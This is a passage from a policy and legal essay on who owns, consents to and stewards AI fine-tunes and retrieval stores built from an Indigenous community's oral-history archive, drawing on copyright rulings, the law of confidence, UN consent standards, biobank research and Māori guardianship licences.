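That case was against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, without any instruction about melody, and received music that resembled the originals. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Suno on 31 July. It reasoned that a copy is any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible to the senses, even with technical help. It compared the weights to an MP3, which discards much of the sound, and to an image file that scatters its information throughout. Under this reasoning, weights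 can contain a copy even if no single weight holds anything recognisable and getting the work out requires special knowledge, such as full access to the weights.

Conventus Law notes that this is a looser test than in the OpenAI case, where the court described the models as having taken over the lyrics completely. In the Suno case, the court considered what the model had taken rather than how much. It also refused to apply the text-mining exception. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court distinguished preparing texts for analysis, which the exception allows, from keeping a work inside the finished model, which goes beyond analysis. Suno can appeal, and the obvious argument for its lawyers is that GEMA supplied the exact lyrics and, for one song, entered the same prompt 176 times. The judges replied that lyrics don't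 determine a tune and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model.

Szpunar's (2026) opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is more favourable to developers, since he considered that EU law generally allows training under the text-mining exception. However, he thought the questions about training were hypothetical in that case and answered them only for completeness. He also reserved the right to refine some of those views later, so the Munich distinction may survive.

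American courts have not decided whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on, though more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, but they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such suits.) Judges have generally rejected the simpler claim that a model infringes merely because its maker trained it on protected works.

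The extraction test would make the legal status of the invented adapter depend on how the university trained it. Zhang, Shang and Li's heavily trained adapter reproduced passages from most of its training documents, and a German court would probably count an adapter like that as a copy of them. An adapter that had learned only grammar and spelling would be much less likely to count as a copy. The same adapter could also be a copy of one interview and not another. A family would have to prove that the adapter had reproduced their own interview, which requires access to the model and probably an expert.

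Where the file is stored also matters. Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that even if Getty wins its appeal, the ruling may cover only the version of Stable Diffusion that people in the UK can download, because the weights behind the web version are on servers abroad. An adapter kept on a foreign server could fall outside the ruling for the same reason.

American law also asks whether the copying involved in training is "fair use". Two California judges ruled in 2025 that it was, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, although the judge in Meta's case stressed that the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. Thomson Reuters won its case against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal research service on its material. *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the result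 in September 2026. The emphasis on market harm is a problem for a community that has never sold its stories. An archive that sells language lessons can point to lost customers, but one that keeps its interviews private on principle has less evidence to give a court, even if it objects more strongly.

None of these cases would give the speakers a right to take over the adapter. If a court found that it copies their interviews, the court could award damages or order an end to its use. Copyright in the weights is also doubtful, because software calculated the numbers and no person chose them. The university controls the adapter mainly by having the file and keeping it secret.

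### Secrets and restricted knowledge

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. The adapter fits this definition well if the university limits access to it, but a sacred story fits badly because its importance to the community does not depend on commercial value. The older law of confidence suits such a story better. It protects non-public information from unauthorised use by someone who received it in confidence, and it requires neither an author nor commercial value.

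An Australian court applied the law of confidence to restricted knowledge in *Foster v Mountford* (1976). In 1940 Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia had told the anthropologist Charles Mountford about sacred sites, objects and ceremonies. Decades later he published much of this information in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council asked the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory to stop the book's sale there, because women, children and uninitiated men might read it. The judge granted an injunction until trial. He accepted that Mountford had received the information in confidence and that its disclosure could seriously disrupt the community.

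This precedent covers more of what a model encodes than copyright does, because it protects knowledge in any wording, so paraphrase is no defence. The duty still bound Mountford 36 years after the conversations. In the invented archive, the precedent would cover much of the material in the 60 restricted interviews. The university knows from their labels that the material is confidential, and using it to train an adapter for general use would probably break that confidence even if the adapter never reproduced a sentence. Anyone who received the adapter and knew how it had been made could owe the same duty.

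*Foster* offers little protection for the other 440 interviews, because the law of confidence does not cover material that anyone may hear. It also stops protecting a secret once the secret is widely known. If someone had already posted a restricted story on a public website, a company that scraped it could argue that there was nothing left to protect. The judge in *Foster* also made only a temporary order in one territory, which courts elsewhere may consider but need not follow.

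### An artist's duty to his clan

*Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998) came closer to recognising a people's interest in a copyright. Johnny Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, had painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole sacred to his clan. A textile company imported fabric printed with a copy of the painting. It admitted infringing his copyright, but a second claimant, George Milpurrurru, continued the case on behalf of the Ganalbingu people. He argued that they owned the copyright in equity, the part of the law that enforces duties of trust and loyalty.

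The Federal Court rejected that claim. Australia's Copyright Act gave copyright to the author, and the judge would not add a form of communal ownership. But he found that Bulun Bulun owed the clan a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, because he had used its ritual knowledge with its permission and under its law. Bulun Bulun could not exploit the painting in a way that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against others who infringed the copyright. If he had refused to sue, the clan might have been able to. Since he had sued and won, the court had nothing more to order.

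The same reasoning could apply to a storyteller who records a clan's story with its permission. If a company bought the storyteller's rights to train an adapter, the clan could try to hold the storyteller to that duty. If the company copied the recording and the storyteller did nothing, the clan could ask to sue in the storyteller's place. This approach respects individual choice better than communal ownership would, because a speaker who tells only her own life story has not used anyone's ritual knowledge and owes no such duty.

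The clan's remedy still depends on someone holding copyright. The clan could not rely on the case if a model had learned only the facts of a story, or if the copyright in a recording had expired. An AI company that never dealt with the clan also does not owe it the duty.

### Wai 262, the WIPO treaty and tribal law

Wai 262 is a claim that six people from different iwi brought to the Waitangi Tribunal in 1991 over Māori knowledge, culture and native species. The Tribunal's 2011 report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, concentrated on kaitiaki, the people or groups responsible for looking after a particular treasure, and did not recommend that Māori own their knowledge outright. It proposed two rules for works and knowledge that have kaitiaki. Anyone could object to an offensive or derogatory public use, and commercial users would have to consult the kaitiaki and, in some cases, get their consent. An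 expert commission would decide disputes.

A commission of that kind could deal with a fine-tune without deciding whether its weights were a copy. A company selling a chatbot built on one iwi's ancestral stories would have to approach that iwi, because its use was commercial and the stories had kaitiaki. A free tool that corrected spelling in everyday Māori would probably need no consent. This seems a better dividing line than copyright's. Companies could fairly complain, though, that kaitiaki are hard to identify, which is one reason the Tribunal wanted a register.

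The Tribunal's recommendations don't bind the government. In 2019 the government began a programme called Te Pae Tawhiti to respond to the report across its departments. The clearest legal result is a 2022 statute that lets a Māori committee block exclusive rights over new varieties of certain plants if granting them would harm kaitiaki relationships too much. By the end of 2025 Parliament had still not created the general commission, so a developer could train a model on published Māori stories without answering to any such body.

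A recent change in international law is even narrower. In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on patents that involve genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. Patent applicants must disclose the country of origin of any plant genetic material their invention is based on, and the Indigenous people or local community that provided any associated traditional knowledge it is based on. Applicants who don't know these must disclose the source instead. A country may not cancel a patent solely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraud. The treaty needs 15 parties to take effect and had only a few at the end of 2025.

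If a drug company searched the invented archive's store for medicinal plants and patented an extract, the treaty could require the company to name the community. The treaty would not require the company to ask permission, and it has no rule about stories, languages or chatbots. WIPO members have discussed broader protection for traditional knowledge and cultural expressions since 2000 but have not agreed on a treaty.

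A community's own law may contain the rules it wants, but enforcing them against outsiders is difficult. In *Montana v United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that tribes generally lack civil authority over non-members on land within a reservation that non-members own. It made exceptions for people who enter consensual relationships with the tribe, such as contracts and leases, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare. Later courts have read both exceptions narrowly. A university that signs a research agreement and records elders on the reservation is subject to the tribal court's jurisdiction, but a company in California that downloads the recordings probably is not, even if it seriously breaches tribal law.

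### What providers' terms and model licences add

A contract can assign rights that these rules leave uncertain, though it binds only the people who sign it. Communities usually encounter two ready-made contracts, a fine-tuning service's terms and a base model's licence.

| Service, on its 2025 terms and documentation | Who controls the fine-tune | May the provider reuse the data? |
|---|---|---|
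| OpenAI's service for businesses | Only the customer may use it, but OpenAI keeps the weights | Not to train its models, unless the customer agrees |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer, through a private copy of the base model on Amazon's servers | Not to improve the base models |
| Together AI | The customer, who can download the weights | Depends on the customer's privacy settings |

"Exclusive use" in the first two cases gives the customer access to the model but not possession of it. If OpenAI retires the base model or closes the account, the customer has no file to run elsewhere. Only Together AI's download comes close to meeting OCAP's possession principle, and only if the service deletes its own copy. Providers change these terms often, so an archive should keep a dated copy of the terms it accepted.

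The business terms don't cover a volunteer or relative who pastes an interview transcript into a personal chatbot account. In 2025 OpenAI could use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user had opted out, so that person could give OpenAI an interview that the archive had excluded from every contract.

If the university uses an open-weight model on its own computers, no service sees the interviews, but the model's licence still applies. The Llama 3.1 Community License lets users modify the model and provides that, as between them and Meta, they own their modifications. Several conditions come with that ownership:

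- Anyone who distributes the fine-tune must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama".
- The name of a distributed fine-tune must begin with "Llama", even if the community wants to name it after an ancestor.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy.
- If a licensee sues anyone on the ground that Llama or its output infringes the licensee's own intellectual property, its licence ends.

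The last condition matters most here. If a community that runs the adapter itself discovers that Meta trained Llama on its published stories and sues for copyright infringement, it loses the right to use the base model, and so can't use the adapter. Meta can reasonably want to avoid supplying a model to someone who is suing over it, but a community should know about this condition before it chooses Llama. Qwen3-8B has fewer restrictions. Its Apache 2.0 licence requires users to keep notices and mark the files they changed, and they lose some rights only if they file a patent lawsuit.

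A base-model licence protects the model's maker but does not require later users to follow the community's rules on restricted stories, so some communities write their own licences.

### If nobody signs anything

Suppose the archive hands over its files after a friendly meeting, the university's staff build all three additions, and nobody signs a contract. Under ordinary common-law rules, the rights would probably be divided as follows.

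| Item | Speakers and families | The archive as a body | The university |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 interviews | Copyright in their own words; a claim in confidence over restricted knowledge | Rights in any recordings it arranged | At most, implied permission for the project discussed at the meeting |
| Glossary prompt | Almost nothing | Possibly the selection of entries, if its staff chose them | Copyright in the instructions |
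| Retrieval store | Copyright in the passages | In the EU or Britain, database right in the collection it compiled | Control of the server; possibly a database right of its own |
| Adapter | A claim against storage if it can reproduce their interviews, strong in Munich and weak in England; a claim in confidence if training used restricted knowledge | The same claim in confidence, if it received the knowledge on those terms | The file, and a trade secret in the weights if it made them lawfully |

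A court could read the meeting as permission for the university to build a research tool, but hardly as permission to sell one. The archive could not grant the university wider rights because it doesn't have them. Hundreds of speakers could object separately, and a single unhappy heir might hold up a tool that everyone else wanted. This gives even people who dislike community control a reason to support some form of collective decision.

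The families have rights, but these are scattered, and almost all are rights to object. None entitles them to a copy of the adapter, a list of who has used it or a say in the next version. If an engineer took the adapter to a new employer, the university would have the simplest claim, for theft of a trade secret. The families would first have to show that the adapter reproduced their words or drew on restricted knowledge, and they would need the university's records to show this. A short signed agreement could change this by transferring any rights that exist in the adapter to a body the community chooses and requiring the university to hand over the file and the training records. That body could then bring its own claim against the engineer.

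## Whose consent is needed, and for which steps?

An agreement between the archive and the university carries only the authority of the people who sign it. In the invented example, the archive could collect forms from all 460 living speakers and still not have the community's consent. A unanimous council resolution would not supply the consent of a speaker who never agreed.

### Individual consent and a people's consent

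Individual consent is one person's permission for others to use that person's words, voice or body. Free, prior and informed consent is a decision by a people, made through its own institutions. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, holds that individual members cannot give this consent, because it protects collective rights.

The study also explains what makes consent free, prior and informed. Consent is free if nobody pressures the people, and it chooses its own representatives and shapes the consultation. It is prior if talks begin while the design is still open and leave enough time for a decision. It is informed if the people receives accurate information, in a language it understands, about the project's nature, size, pace, scope and reversibility. For an adapter, reversibility matters most. Before training, the university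 would have to explain that it might not be able to remove one family's interviews afterwards.

The study is mainly about governments and projects on Indigenous land, such as mines. But it also cites a lending standard that requires consent for commercial use of a people's cultural knowledge. A paid chatbot that retells a people's stories would count as such a use.

### When a speaker and the community disagree

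Suppose a woman wants her interview in the adapter and the council refuses. If the interview is about her own childhood and work, the council can leave it out of the community's adapter but should have no power to stop her giving it to another project. If she describes a ceremony that her clan taught her on certain conditions, her permission is not enough, for the same reason that the painter Bulun Bulun could not use his clan's designs however he liked.

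Many interviews contain both personal memories and descriptions of ceremony. The archive can separate them passage by passage, train on the speaker's memories and leave out the ceremony. People will disagree about which passages to leave out, and the council should not be the only judge when an interview criticises the council.

In the reverse case, the community agrees and a speaker refuses. His refusal should stand even if everyone knows the story he tells, because the archive can ask someone else to tell it. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women likewise says in its *General recommendation No. 39 on the rights of Indigenous women and girls* (2022) that nobody should neglect women's rights in pursuit of group interests. The best argument for overriding him is that he may be the last person who knows the story, so his refusal would deprive future generations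 of it. But if the archive used his words against his will, other people would have good reason to stop recording theirs.

The archive needs permission from both the speaker and the community to include shared knowledge, and either can refuse. As a result, it will leave out some material that most people would have liked to include.

### The Guarani Mbya writing assistant

Some members of a community may welcome a tool that its leaders do not want. In 2023 the Tenondé Porã community, about 1,500 people on the outskirts of São Paulo, invited researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo into its high school. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes 14 weekly workshops in which students tried a prototype writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, with a dictionary, word prediction and a basic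 translator. The students spoke the language fluently but were still learning to write it, and some became interested in using computers to write better.

The students also told the researchers that they sometimes used Guarani as a code to talk privately in the public forums of an online game. A good, publicly available translation tool would have ended that privacy. Fast internet had reached the community only a year earlier, and people were still debating which websites and apps to allow.

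After four months, the community asked the team to suspend the work while it deliberated, and the researchers agreed. They had collected no language data in the workshops and had a rule against releasing models or testing tools without the community's express authorisation.

Tanner and Kerry described this as a pause, but the project did not resume. *Processos e Produtos do Projeto “Processamento Ético de Línguas Indígenas”* (Finbow, Storto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders were uncomfortable with machine translation of their language and that the team discarded the translator. The researchers thought the leaders also feared that someone might hack the tool and expose religious or political content. Two Baré communities in the Amazon then asked for a translator for their own language, Nheengatu.

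The refusal worked because the researchers had not released the translator and were willing to give it up. The students also lost a tool that might have helped them write. About 6,000 people in Brazil speak Guarani Mbya. The community that ended the project includes at most a quarter of them, and others might have wanted it to continue. The team had built the translator from published dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales with their authors' consent, but an author's permission to use a dictionary does not show that the speakers want a translator.

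### Nine separate permissions

According to the UN Expert Mechanism, a people must be able to consent to each relevant aspect of a project, and a general statement that ignores its later phases is not enough. A model customisation has at least nine steps that deserve their own decision:

- **Recording** creates a copy of someone's words that may outlive them.
- **Digitising** makes that copy cheap to duplicate and send.
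- **Indexing for retrieval** lets a user find every mention of a person or place in seconds.
- **Fine-tuning** combines everyone's words in one set of weights.
- **Testing by outsiders** exposes the model's answers before anyone knows what they reveal.
- **Release** puts copies where nobody can recall them.
- **Synthetic speech** lets users make a real person's voice say anything.
- **Merging with another model** joins the community's material to data that it has not examined.
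- **Moving to a new base model** repeats the training under another company's licence, with different results.

If the archive asked its 460 living speakers all nine questions, it would have to collect 4,140 answers. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, have faced the same problem for decades.

### Broad, staged and continuing consent

*Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* defines the three main alternatives biobanks have to asking donors to consent to each study. Under broad consent, donors agree once to many future studies, with some restrictions. Under staged consent, usually called tiered consent, they accept some categories of research and refuse others. Under continuing consent, usually called dynamic consent, they receive regular information online and can change their choices.

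Broad consent is inexpensive, and many donors accept it. In *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, participants in 23 of 34 interviews in Malawi and South Africa preferred broad or staged consent to giving permission for one study only, partly because destroying leftover samples and collecting new ones is expensive. Swiss respondents were more cautious. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, a survey of 5,086 people, 39.0% wanted to be asked about each project, 17.7% wanted to be asked only once, and 29.4% thought it depended on the project.

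A regulator can also reject broad consent after everyone has signed. *Dynamic Consent* reports that Sweden's data regulator suspended the LifeGene biobank in 2013. The regulator thought the consent described the research too vaguely to satisfy forthcoming rules.

The CHRIS health study in northern Italy has used continuing consent since 2011 (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*). By 2018 only 22 of about 13,000 participants had changed their choices, according to *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*. People's views may be stable, but the low number is probably partly because few people think about a form they completed years ago. Participants do review their choices when someone prompts them, and *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites evidence that first preferences do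 not reliably predict later opinions. An archive should therefore contact its speakers and not just give them a website. But it should not contact them too often, because people who get too many requests may drop out or agree without thinking, according to *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*.

Many speakers may still agree to share if they are given a real choice. In the Australian genetic screening project that *Individuals' preferences* describes, about 80% of participants agreed to share their data. At that rate, 368 of the archive's 460 living speakers would agree. But only 32% of participants who had asked questions about the use of their data agreed to share it for medical research, compared with 82% overall. The researchers concluded that these people would probably have made restrictive choices anyway. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as proof that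 everybody understood the question.

*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* describes a compromise called dynamic broad consent. Patients give general permission, then receive regular news of planned studies and can withdraw from any of them. This would suit routine work such as rebuilding the archive's index. It is too weak for public release or a synthetic voice, because a speaker who misses one message could permanently lose control of the result. For those steps, silence should count as refusal. The biobank studies concern individual donors, so they offer little guidance on how often a community should renew its decision.

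### Continued consent and ten questions for companies

In a document last revised in June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, Endangered Languages Project and Pine ask companies to secure "free, prior, informed and continued consent" throughout an AI project. This includes consent before a company deploys or distributes a model, its training data or synthetic speech. They want participating communities to own the data and models entirely, and they oppose any open-source release without clear consent from a "community language authority". Under these terms, a community could approve a prototype, hear it make mistakes and then refuse to let anyone publish it.

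The document also gives communities ten sets of questions to put to companies:

1. What do you intend to build, and how do you get consent before you create and publish it?
2. Where did your data come from, how do you treat "public domain" material, and do you ask communities as well as copyright holders?
3. What are your policies on sourcing data and publishing models?
4. How do your policies fit OCAP, CARE and the FAIR principles?
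5. How do you involve communities, and for how long?
6. Which qualified speakers check a model before release, and how do you verify that they have a mandate to share or verify what belongs to their community?
7. Who takes part in assessing the risks?
8. How do you prevent the release of poor models, and how do you respond to objections?
9. How do you pay communities and share the benefits?
10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why are you doing this work?

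The sixth question is awkward for any company that hires a few fluent speakers as checkers, because a fluent speaker may have no authority to share the language's stories. None of the ten questions directly covers whether the company would stop if a community refused. A company could answer them all with a polished account of its procedures, so a community should also ask this and get the answer in a contract.

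### Who may speak for a community

The UN Expert Mechanism lets each people choose its own representatives but expects outsiders to check that a body has the mandate it claims. For a language model, there are four obvious candidates to represent the community.

An elected council can sign a contract and answers to voters, but its members may know little about the stories, and colonial governments imposed some councils in place of older institutions. Elders are more likely to know which knowledge is restricted and why, but the community may have no way to replace them if they decide badly. Families have the best claim over their own relatives' interviews but cannot decide for other families. A language authority can judge the quality of a model's language, but people may dispute its authority even over spelling. The Standing Rock reservation adopted a standard Lakota spelling because it was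 easier to teach, according to *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026), although many Lakota object to having a standard at all.

It makes sense to divide the work, so that elders decide what is restricted, families decide about their own interviews, and the language authority reports on quality before the council signs. The community should agree in advance how large a majority it needs, as the Expert Mechanism recommends, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the vote.

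People can run a language project without having a mandate to release its results. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation platform that speakers of Hula in Papua New Guinea started, designed and now run, and whose data they control. The four reviewers are the administrators of a WhatsApp group about the language, and 77 people have translated sentences. That is plenty of authority for collecting short everyday sentences. But Hula has about 10,000 speakers, and those who haven't taken part should have a say in whether the data is used to build a public model of their language.

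### Can leaders silence their own members?

When leaders consent on a community's behalf, they can exclude women, dissenters and minorities. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women finds that men often dominate Indigenous justice systems, leaving women little opportunity to raise concerns or hold decision-making positions. It also criticises laws that stop women who marry outsiders from passing on their Indigenous status, so a vote based on an official membership list might exclude those women's children.

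In the invented archive, a council of men might approve the release of interviews about childbirth that women gave to other women. The council might also exclude interviews that describe violence by its own members. The women could stop the release by refusing individually, but they could not use a refusal to make the council include an interview it had excluded.

One reply is that the committee considers both collective and individual rights essential. It also says that Indigenous peoples must control how others collect, store, interpret and share data about them. The UN Expert Mechanism similarly asks communities to include women and young people in their decisions and to record differing opinions in any agreement. Another reply is that if only individual consent were required, a developer could approach the members most likely to agree and ignore everyone else.

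These replies answer the objection to consent by leaders only if dissenters can do more than record their disagreement. Women should decide about knowledge that belongs to women, and anyone the council excludes should be free to publish their own life story elsewhere.

### Hard cases

**Dead speakers.** Forty of the archive's speakers have died. The heirs who own the copyright may not be the relatives whom custom makes responsible for the dead person's words, so the university may need permission from both. The family and community can reasonably approve retraining for a purpose the speaker accepted. But a synthetic voice produces statements the person never made, so nobody should build one unless the person agreed to it before dying. The archive should ask its 460 living speakers now what they want to happen after they die.

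**Members living elsewhere.** Hula speakers in cities pay into a prize fund that gives villagers 0.10 kina for each sentence they translate. These city speakers may use the language less in daily life, but they want to help keep it and deserve a vote on a public release. Contributing money should not give them extra votes, and people who live beside a sacred site should have more say over interviews that reveal its location.

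**Material already public.** *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* describes software for reading old Lakota documents. The documents are in the public domain, but the researchers did not release or link to them because some tribal members believe the general population should not have them. This makes the results harder for other scientists to check. Consent can still govern a new use of published material, such as turning scattered pages into a searchable index, though it cannot make a published story secret again. Tanner and Kerry report that the IBM and São Paulo researchers took a similar approach to Bible translations, which they classified as potentially "toxic" data and would not use in a deployed system without the community's explicit agreement.

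**Knowledge shared by neighbours.** Several Amazonian peoples speak Nheengatu and write it in at least four ways. The São Paulo team made agreements with speakers and, in 2025, with the federation of Indigenous organisations of the Rio Negro. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, trained translation models largely on published texts, including Brazil's official translation of its constitution. They wrote to the Nheengatu Language Academy and got no answer. They say they do not treat silence as consent, but they released the models openly. They also treat no single institution as the authority on Nheengatu, which is fair, but that is a reason to ask several bodies rather than go ahead after one fails to reply. One people's refusal should not stop its neighbours from building a tool with their own everyday texts, but if they share a sacred story, each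 should have to agree before anyone uses it.

If only initiated men may hear a story, the archive cannot summarise it for the whole council before a vote. Informed consent is still possible, because the people deciding need to understand the project, not the story. Engineers can explain the adapter to the men who know the story, who can then agree or refuse, and set conditions, without giving reasons. The council then approves the procedure. Testing is harder, since only someone who knows the story can tell whether the model has revealed it. If those men are unwilling to run the tests themselves, the archive should leave the story out.

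### The paradox of participation

Even a well-run refusal has drawbacks. Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues, in *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "paradox of participation". A people that wants a generative model to represent it has to supply training data, and then loses control of what it has shared. If it stays out, the model keeps its Western biases. Spotted Elk quotes Anne Torill Nordsletta, a director at a Norwegian e-health centre, who argues that inclusion means Indigenous peoples should not be "invisible in the data".

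The paradox is weaker for a customisation than for a company's base model, where a community usually cannot decide what happens after it hands over its texts. Te Hiku Media, for example, shares its speech recogniser without handing over the weights. This arrangement does little for a student overseas who asks an ordinary chatbot about Māori history, because the chatbot's weights have not changed.

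A community can share its knowledge later but cannot reliably take it back, so it has good reason to wait when the terms are poor. It can record an elder this year and decide about training ten years later. The usual argument against waiting, that elders are dying, is therefore a reason to record them now, not to agree to training now. A community can also give companies everyday sentences and corrections to false claims while withholding its stories.

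### Consent for the invented archive

The table assumes the community has chosen a committee with members from the council, the elders, each of the ten families and the language authority. The archive should ask speakers about release before training begins. Otherwise, if a speaker allowed training but then refused release, the university would have to train a second adapter without that interview.

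| Step | Speaker, or family of a dead speaker | Community | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Each speaker agrees and states wishes for use after death | Elders advise if the subject is restricted | At each new interview |
| Digitising | Permission for each interview | Committee decides who may hold copies | When a new organisation wants a copy |
| Indexing for retrieval | Permission for each interview | Committee sets access rules; the 60 restricted interviews stay out unless their holders approve | When a new group of users wants access |
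| Fine-tuning | Permission for each interview | Committee approves by the agreed majority and leaves out the 60 restricted interviews | When the purpose changes |
| Testing by outsiders | Notice to every contributor | Community members test first, then the committee chooses the outsiders | For each new group of testers |
| Release | Separate permission, obtained before training | Vote open to members everywhere | For each new version or licence |
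| Synthetic speech | The speaker's own explicit permission, given while alive | Committee approves each use | For each new use |
| Merging with another model | Notice if the purpose stays the same, otherwise new permission | Committee examines the other model and decides | At every merge |
| Moving to a new base model | Notice if the purpose stays the same, otherwise new permission | Committee checks the licence and test results and decides | At every move |

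## Who should hold and run the customisation day to day?

A committee that grants permissions may meet only a few times a year. Between meetings, somebody has to keep the server running, decide who gets a password and notice when a user behaves oddly. A steward is the person or body that does this for others without owning the customisation outright. A careless steward can undo months of consultation, for example by giving a visiting researcher a copy of the adapter.

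### Guardianship and ownership

The Māori word kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, comes from *tiaki*, to care for or watch over, and a kaitiaki is a guardian. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) quotes the scholar Merata Kawharu, who describes obligations to ancestors and descendants as well as to the living. A guardian may not sell a thing or let it rot, as an owner usually may. Te Hiku therefore calls itself the kaitiaki of the recordings it holds, not their owner, and promises to return any benefit to the people they came from.

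A guardian can also fail by being too cautious. The article warns that fear of exploitation can lead people to keep knowledge from their own relatives, so that it stops passing between generations. By that standard, an archive that never let anyone use its adapter would be a poor kaitiaki.

Anyone who already has the file can claim to be its "steward". A university could call itself the steward of the invented archive's adapter without changing its own behaviour. The claim means much more if the community can dismiss the steward and make it hand everything to a successor.

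Guardianship also needs a legal form, because a body with no rights in the adapter may not be able to sue anyone who takes it. A trust is the nearest common-law equivalent of guardianship. Trustees hold legal title to the adapter but must use it for the beneficiaries or for a stated purpose, and a court can remove trustees who don't.

### Six possible stewards

New Zealand already has several kinds of steward. Tribal leaders set up a charitable trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, in 2019 to run data projects for them, as Kukutai (2024) recounts in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. The trust's platform supplies tribes with government statistics and has a closed area where tribal managers can add their own. Āhau, a Māori company, makes software for family histories. Families encrypt their records and keep them on their own devices or on a computer run by their kin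 group, so the company has no records to hand over or lose.

One audiovisual archive shares more authority than most. Its framework, according to Scoop, puts kaitiaki on an equal footing with depositors and copyright holders, and lets them speak for their collections while the archive looks after the material.

| Steward | Whom it answers to | What it can refuse | What happens when money or staff run out |
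|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal government | Voters, under its own law | Any outside user, and research on its territory | It can draw on its general budget, but the model competes with housing and clinics |
| Community company | Its members or shareholders | Any customer | A liquidator may try to sell its assets, including the adapter |
| Trust | Its beneficiaries or stated purpose, with a court behind them | Anything outside that purpose | The trustees must find a successor, and the purpose still binds the assets |
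| University | Its governing body and funders, and the community only by agreement | Whatever its contract does not oblige it to do | The grant ends and the files may sit on a server that nobody maintains |
| Archive | Its board and, under their agreements, depositors | Uses outside the terms of deposit | It probably keeps the files but may stop running the model |
| Vendor | Its shareholders and paying customers | Any use that its terms forbid | It closes the service, and customers keep only what they can export |

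A tribal government has the best claim to represent its people, but it is also the body its members are most likely to criticise. If the council ran the archive's chatbot, it could see which members had asked about interviews that mention the council. This is a good reason to have someone else run the chatbot day to day, even if the council appoints them.

Universities have the engineers and computers that most communities lack. Their main weakness as hosts is the make-up of their boards. Carroll and colleagues insist that Indigenous peoples are rights-holders, not stakeholders like industry partners or charities. A board that gave the community one seat in nine would treat it as a stakeholder.

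For the invented archive, the best holder looks like a trust whose trustees come from the ten families, with the university as a hired operator that the trust can replace. The trust would have to pay for legal advice and accounts every year, and in a small community the same six people may already sit on every committee. If the only customisation were the 200-word glossary, a trust would be excessive and the archive could keep the file itself.

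### The Kaitiakitanga Licence

Te Hiku Media publishes its guardianship licence in several versions, one for each tool. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the version for the online service behind its speech recogniser, covers the data, "the models derived from the data" and the tools built from both. It puts into licence terms the principle of Māori algorithmic sovereignty that authority over data extends to a model trained on it.

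Anyone who sends a recording to the service remains that recording's kaitiaki, and may let Te Hiku use it to improve the service if the customs attached to the recording allow it. For example, an iwi station could have a funeral speech transcribed without giving Te Hiku any claim to it. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* contrasts this with Google's 2021 terms, under which people who uploaded material gave Google the right to make derivative works from it.

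Kukutai lists the uses the licence forbids: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Everyone who wants access must first sign a binding agreement not to do these things. If a signatory breaks the agreement, Te Hiku can sue for breach of contract without proving that a model's weights are a copy of anything. It has no such claim against someone who gets the material from a signatory without signing the agreement themselves.

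The version for Te Hiku Media's transcription website, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, is stricter in one respect. It makes any attempt to use the site to build Māori datasets or language models a "direct violation". This stops a company from training a rival recogniser on thousands of transcripts produced by Te Hiku's model. But the rule has no exception for Māori developers. If another iwi transcribed its elders' recordings on the site, it would remain kaitiaki of the recordings but would need Te Hiku's agreement before training its own model on the transcripts. Te Hiku would presumably agree, but one iwi organisation would then be deciding what another iwi may do with its own elders' words.

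Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, Rongo, collects nothing unless the user chooses to share. According to its licence, the app processes recordings on the phone, and a user who shares one makes Te Hiku the kaitiaki of both the recording and the scores the model gave it. Processing on the phone is very good for privacy, but it requires at least part of a model to be on every user's phone, where a skilled person might extract it.

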